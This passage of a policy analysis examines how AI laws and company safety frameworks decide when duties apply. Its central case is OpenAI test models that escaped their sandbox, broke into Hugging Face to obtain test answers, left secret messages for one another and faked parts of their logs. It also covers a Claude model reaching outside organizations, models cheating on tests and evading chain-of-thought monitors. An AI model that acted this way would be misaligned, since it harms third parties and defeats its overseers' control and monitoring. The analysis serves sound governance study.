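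Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarizes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that perplexity, which developers measure after pretraining, misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same perplexity but rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but rates 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

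OpenAI's perplexity scores also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so a perplexity limit would have missed almost all the progress between them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would miss, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once a cap had given developers a strong reason to work on other methods.

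Kaplan's second drawback is that the number is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training to worsen its score without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, whereas Nvidia had to sell a slower chip. The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore increase risk by steering developers toward the more dangerous way of gaining the same ability.

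Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But the figures for GPT-4o and o1 support Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz, who welcomed OpenAI's proposal, had made the same objection a few days earlier. Kaplan would still track perplexity, along with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. If crossing the threshold on any one of these measures triggered the limit, a company would gain little by gaming perplexity, but if it had to cross all four, it would only need to hold down whichever was easiest to manipulate.

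## Definitions and trigger conditions that decide when a duty applies

A developer above every compute and revenue threshold may still owe nothing until a particular event happens, such as an accident or the release of a model. If the law defines that event too narrowly, the duty never starts in cases that its drafters worried about. Somebody also has to recognize the event, and if that is left to the company, officials may not learn that there was anything to decide.

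### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source and said that one of the models was more capable than anything it had released.

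California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same words. The definition has four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion worth of damage.
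3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the July break-in. It falls outside the first three categories because they require a scale of actual harm that did not occur. Under the third category, a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, so the break-in does not qualify even though many people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its models.

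The fourth category requires no injury, but all of its elements must be present. On deception, Arnold and Llerena saw arguments both ways. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But one could also argue that they had simply used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. More evidence came out in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a monitor than leaving a test environment does, so the case for deception is stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

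Commentators disagree about the evaluation element. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer or attack a real company. The wording supports their reading, though a developer could reply that turning off a model's safety filters and asking it to hack invites behavior of this kind.

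Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, a material increase in catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The break-in did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing 50 deaths. Autonomous hacking ability does make the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. If any improvement were enough, the element would exclude almost nothing. The definition also gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

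A definition that joins several uncertain elements with "and" is narrower than it looks. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 percent chance that the evaluation exclusion doesn't apply, and a 30 percent chance that the court would find a material increase in risk. If these are independent, the chance that the company had to report is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17 percent, so the lawyer could in good faith advise against reporting.

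Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the test is circular. Determining whether a model was deceiving its developer, or how much the episode reveals about future risk, often requires facts that only an investigation would uncover. Incident reports are supposed to supply such facts, but under these laws the developer has to settle these questions before it has any duty to report.

### What the state decided, and what it learned

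At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. This is the view of the office that receives the reports, not a court ruling, and Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

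The public knows about OpenAI's part in the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it and gave outside investigators access. The company limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

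A mandatory report might have revealed even less. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymized and aggregated information.

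Other laws have their own triggers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the break-in. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such cases can penalize a company for harm that others have already discovered, but they are a poor substitute for a reporting duty when nobody outside the company knows anything happened.

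In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over a German wiki in May and used it as a message board, but only after Reuters had reported the episode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, OpenAI says that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior and that the company is working with dozens of government agencies. OpenAI is right that no such standard exists, but that left the company to choose what to disclose and when, which incident reporting laws are meant to change.

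### Models that a company uses but does not release

All of this happened before any release, when AI laws tend to be weakest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also let a model read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which an ordinary customer's chatbot can do. Customers, journalists and independent researchers, who notice problems in public products, never see these internal models.

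SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on a new model starts only when the developer releases it. Both laws cover internal use separately. A large developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the output. A model can also go from experiment to daily tool over several months without anyone making the decision that triggers the review.

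Large developers must also send California's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the provision, as quoted on the office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" as long as it tells the office in writing. The word "reasonable" must rule out some schedules, but the law leaves unclear whether six months or a year would be too long.

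The phrase "any assessment" leaves another gap, since a developer that carries out no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it has a reason to assess less often or less carefully. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring developers to follow a framework that covers internal use, but each developer writes its own framework.

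Each large developer sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Suppose one developer's criterion is a 10 percent improvement in a single update, and its staff improve an internal model by 2 percent every week. After 13 weeks the model is 29 percent better (1.02^13 ≈ 1.29), but no single update has come near the trigger. Kwon and Casper see a similar problem in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for reassessment when a provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier safety case.

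Officials can check little of this from outside the company. To show that a duty applies to an internal model, they need to know that the model exists, what it can do and how the company uses it, but often they can demand that information only after showing that the duty applies. New York eases the problem by making large developers register, though the register doesn't tell the state which models they are running. California has no register but protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, so it relies heavily on one of them recognizing a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

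### "Placing on the market" and Europe's research exemption

The EU's AI Act is largely a product law, and its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places one "on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. On a simple reading, these provisions don't cover a model that never leaves the laboratory.

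Kwon and Casper find a less simple reading, under which the Act covers most models that do real work inside the company that made them. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use. A recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, adds that a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies almost always build a model into a system before putting it to work, by connecting it to tools and data. A separate exemption protects systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested where these boundaries lie.

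Their argument applies better to a model that writes a company's software than to one that is only being tested. OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. Bot Mutiny, which relays the interview, also quotes an unnamed Commission official who said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which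 has customers in the EU.

The Commission had taken a broader position a month earlier. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its statement that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The two statements would be consistent if the duty exists throughout development but the Commission enforces it only after an escape. In that case, if two developers contained their models equally badly, only the one whose model got out and reached somebody in Europe would face an inquiry. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks staff and political support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that applying those powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive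 questions".

The EU's duty to report incidents also depends mostly on harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the American definition, it sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion, so it covers much more. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, and applies even to models that a company never releases. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act, but that similar incidents in the future may not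 be.

It is less clear whether the May incidents triggered a reporting duty. OpenAI eventually filed an EU report on the German wiki, but The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody had shown measurable harm. No deadline obviously applies when a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend but with no concrete consequence. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another incident in May, in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission has not issued a decision finding that OpenAI broke the Act.

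The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have so far produced only requests for information and replies. Anthropic's case concerns a Claude model that reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could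 count as a failure to assess risk during internal research despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts that theory and fines either company, the EU courts may have to decide how far the exemption extends.

### Employers who decide whether a hiring law covers them

New York City has longer experience with a law that leaves companies to decide whether it covers them. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, concerns software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

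The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, the law applies if an employer gives 40 percent of the weight to the software's score, 35 percent to an interview and 25 percent to experience. It no longer applies if the employer changes those weights, which outsiders can't see, to 34, 35 and 31 percent, even though the software is the same and nearly as influential.

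*Null Compliance* (2024) tried to measure the effect in the law's first months. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The study doesn't conclude that violations were widespread, because an employer with no published audit might have had no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have been breaking the law. The researchers could therefore count employers that had complied but not those that had violated the law, a state of public knowledge they called "null compliance".

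The published audits were suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits were above that level. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided not to publish. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could invite a discrimination claim. Such a claim can cost far more than the penalty for not publishing, which was at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counted one violation a day.

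Publication increased later, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024. But the denominator was still unknown, which also hampered the city's enforcement agency. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had not disclosed that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

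State auditors also reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The difference suggests that the definition was only part of the problem, since more careful reviewers found many more potential violations using the same definition. The city agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

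### Reasons to keep a trigger narrow

Narrow triggers have respectable defenses, and one is political. SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had worked to produce a bill that was meaningful and that the governor would sign, after the governor had vetoed his stronger bill the year before. Without concessions such as the actual-harm requirement, California might have had no reporting duty at all. (OpenAI, which had opposed the vetoed bill, has called for a stronger SB 53 since the break-in.)

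Another argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones would produce too many irrelevant reports. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a law required a report whenever a model tried to get around a restriction, a large developer might file thousands. At 20,000 reports a year and half an hour for each, a regulator would spend 10,000 hours reading them, the work of about five full-time employees, for one company. The few reports that mattered would be easy to miss. Reporting also takes up the developer's time, possibly while its engineers are trying to stop an attack.

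Arnold and Llerena accept that these costs are real but think a trigger should be broader when the duty requires less work. Many kinds of event can safely trigger a duty to send a few lines, but few should trigger a full investigation. Companies could report minor events in periodic summaries, and in an emergency they could send a bare notice first and the details later. By that standard, the state laws' triggers are too narrow for the very light report the laws require, since in most categories they apply only after injury or death. Agreement on a better design still isn't close. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals differ in their design choices and policy goals, and sometimes conflict.

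The hardest objection to answer is that if reporting an incident can lead to fines and lawsuits, companies will look less hard for incidents and describe them less frankly. New York employers had the same incentive when deciding whether to commission a bias audit. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reassure AI companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This doesn't promise them immunity for what the report reveals.

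Voluntary disclosure also penalizes candor, and less evenly. In July, KQED could identify only two frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission is now preparing to investigate those two. A rival that had a similar accident and kept quiet would have avoided that attention. A broad duty to report would at least oblige the rival to disclose too, provided somebody could detect its failure to report.

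## Safety frameworks and commitments that companies write for themselves

Incident-reporting laws let a company judge whether it has anything to report. SB 53's central duty gives the company more freedom, because the company also writes the rules it must follow. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

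Companies devised this arrangement before any government did. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's policy made "if-then" commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply a certain safeguard or pause. The practice became an international commitment with the Seoul pledge of May 2024, and California has also written it into law.

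### The Seoul pledge in practice

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and most published something. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft that was largely placeholders and took another six months to finish it. The International AI Safety Report also found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess compliance.

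Companies were slower to publish safety results for particular models. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and international bodies. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later it had not published one. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the product, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. A late report doesn't mean that the testing was bad, but outsiders had little else to judge the testing by, and nobody could fine a company for breaking the pledge.

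### How a penalty makes promises vaguer

SB 53 attaches a fine to promises of this kind. That gives a company more reason to keep the promises in its framework and less reason to put them there. Suppose a framework contains 40 specific promises, and each has a 5 percent chance of going wrong in a given year because somebody skips a test or misses a deadline. If these failures are independent, the chance that the company breaks at least one promise is:

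```
with 40 promises:  1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87 percent
with 5 promises:   1 − 0.95^5  ≈ 23 percent
```

A company that deletes 35 of its 40 promises cuts its legal risk by almost three-quarters without making any model safer. It could get much the same protection by keeping all 40 and adding "where appropriate" to 35 of them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the company's framework under SB 53, has firmer commitments on paperwork than on the risks themselves. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least once every 12 months, decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and publish material changes within 30 days. When dealing with risks, it estimates them using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", "may" ask outside experts for advice, and relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.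 The framework does rule out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI sets those levels.

Some of this hedging is honest. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" because researchers have only begun to study how to measure that risk, and no company could yet keep a promise to measure it precisely. Readers therefore can't tell from vague wording alone whether a company is avoiding a duty or admitting ignorance.

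### Why lawmakers chose this approach

Lawmakers built on the companies' frameworks partly because of the companies' expertise and the pace of change in AI, but also for political reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and then signed the narrower SB 53, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Companies also wanted to avoid writing different documents for different governments. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with similar regimes elsewhere and pointed out that it was about to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Gallagher criticizes the result but accepts that no bill could have passed without building on existing industry practice.

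Other industries have followed rules like this for decades. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named the approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under management-based regulation, a government requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them, rather than telling them which methods to use or which results to reach. Coglianese and Lazer thought it most useful when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and when officials can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI meets the second condition, since nobody can directly measure how much a model has raised the chance of a catastrophe. But Coglianese and Lazer also saw that officials who can't measure the result will have trouble telling a good plan from a bad one.

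The best evidence for the approach comes from pollution control. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 factories and found that releases fell further at those subject to the planning laws. Since the late 1990s, US meat plants have had to identify and monitor the points where contamination can occur. The effect of their plans is harder to tell because the government introduced limits on salmonella in the same rule.

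Oil refineries are a less encouraging example. A federal rule had required them since 1992 to analyze their hazards and write safe operating procedures, but in 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that safety at the refinery had been deteriorating for years and that the federal workplace safety agency had not prioritized planned inspections of such plants.

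An AI company is more like the refinery than the factory. Factories reported their toxic releases to a public federal register every year, so anyone could see whether their plans were working. A refinery that neglects its plan can look much like a safe one until it explodes, and an AI company with a hollow framework can also look safe until something goes wrong. Bennear's results show that mandatory planning can change what companies do, but they come from an industry where outsiders could see the effects.

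Disputes over AI frameworks began almost as soon as SB 53 took effect. Critics have accused frontier developers of reinterpreting, ignoring and rewriting their own promises when those promises became inconvenient, and of replacing the documents that contained them.

### Reinterpreting a promise

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's main safety policy at the time was its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by capability and sets safeguards for those rated "High". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

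The framework calls for safeguards against two dangers: misuse by customers and misalignment, which here means that the model itself deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages their work. OpenAI dealt with misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and checking the identity of people who often use its riskier hacking abilities. The safeguards against misalignment apply when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these in place, and so had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

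In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that every internal deployment of a High-cybersecurity model required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It didn't believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards weren't required. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

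In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson was "confident in our compliance" and said that proxy tests and internal experts' judgment had shown no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

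The system card weakens OpenAI's position in two places. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For hacking, however, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have owed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

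The card also describes OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use, which was asynchronous and so didn't check actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment. If the critics are right about what the framework required, OpenAI has come close to conceding that it didn't meet those requirements.

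OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as safety policy, because a model that hacks well but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to get away with sabotaging its developer. OpenAI also published the facts its critics used against it and reported that its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But a sensible rule may differ from the one a company promised to follow. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can write an unclear promise and then be the first to interpret it.

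In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were still asking whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. The break-in doesn't settle the February dispute, because it mainly involved a different, unreleased model, but safeguards on internal use are meant to prevent this kind of event.

Google faced a similar dispute the same month. On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson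 replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests by Google had shown the model was safe to release.

The existing evaluations were in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from November. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series". Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, which would mean that the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. A trade press article, Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026), gives the inference some support by describing the Deep Think upgrade as the technical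 foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, this does not show that the two were the same model, and Google had told the Midas Project otherwise.

Even if Google's first answer is accurate, it has a problem, because the promise depends on how much performance has improved. A company can improve performance a great deal without changing the underlying model, for example by letting it think for longer. The two scores aren't a fair measure of the update, since one comes from a mode that reasons for longer and the other from the ordinary model. But if the update did bring a material improvement, Google's framework called for new evaluations regardless of the underlying model. The additional evaluations Google mentioned may have met that requirement, but outsiders couldn't tell, because Google had described them only in a sentence to a watchdog.

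### Replacing the document that the law enforces

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, but lets it choose which document is the framework. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. On this account, California could enforce only Anthropic's vague commitments, because the detailed ones were voluntary.

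Anthropic describes the Compliance Framework more favorably but doesn't dispute that there are two tracks. According to its announcement, the framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, explains the company's "approach to mitigations", and largely reflects practices it had followed for years. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework", and when it published that version, it said it meets its legal requirements through documents including the Compliance Framework.

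OpenAI made a similar move five months later, announcing the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28. OpenAI (2026) said that the new document addresses specific legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The clause at issue in February is therefore now in a policy that OpenAI no longer presents as its SB 53 framework.

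The new document's second tier for hacking risk repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, including the ability to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". But the document attaches no misalignment safeguards to that tier. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations instead, and it covers internal models only "in some cases". If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, critics would have much less specific wording to hold the company to under SB 53.

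Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If every promise were enforceable, a company that promised more than its competitors would take on more legal risk, and would probably stop promising more. A voluntary policy also lets a company try ideas that may not work. OpenAI gives a similar reason, describing the Preparedness Framework as partly a way to advance the science of managing severe risks. But keeping two documents undermines a main argument for SB 53, that the law would make companies' existing promises binding. Some of the more demanding promises are now outside the documents that the law enforces, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to what a company says about its voluntary policy.

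### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow the new framework. The framework sets out three risk tiers for hacking, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it lists harmful manipulation as a fourth category. According to Forlini, OpenAI assigned no tier in any category when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53 over the year.

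OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objects that the framework has no category for loss of control, which had become the most prominent risk after the summer's incidents.

The text of the Frontier Governance Framework partly supports each side. In OpenAI's favor, it never explicitly commits OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model. It qualifies the use of tiers with "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and gives no table of tiers for manipulation. But OpenAI also states there that it reviews the risk tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and that it documents the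 results of its assessments in a model report, which it says is the transparency report that SB 53 requires. It is hard to see how OpenAI could do both without recording the model's tier, at least for hacking and weapons, where the framework doesn't call the tiers exploratory.

A stated tier for loss of control would have given readers important information. The framework's second tier describes a model that can do the work of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to try. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This evidence raises the real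 possibility that Astra belongs in the second tier but doesn't prove it, and readers have to work out the answer for themselves.

Forlini couldn't establish why OpenAI left the tiers out. The omission may have been deliberate, or one team may have written the legal document while another kept producing safety reports in the old format. xAI more clearly set its own rule aside when it released a coding model that failed the honesty threshold xAI had published a week earlier, and said the threshold didn't apply to that model.

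### Rewriting a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it would have to slow down at ruinous commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

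The problem Karnofsky describes is another case of Goodhart's law. Once a test result can stop a company's most valuable project, the people running the test have a reason to hope for a particular answer, and evidence about AI capabilities is often unclear enough to support more than one. One remedy is to have outsiders run or check the test. Version 3.0 partly does this by introducing regular risk reports and providing for external review of them. But it also dropped the pause, which was the consequence that had made the test results matter.

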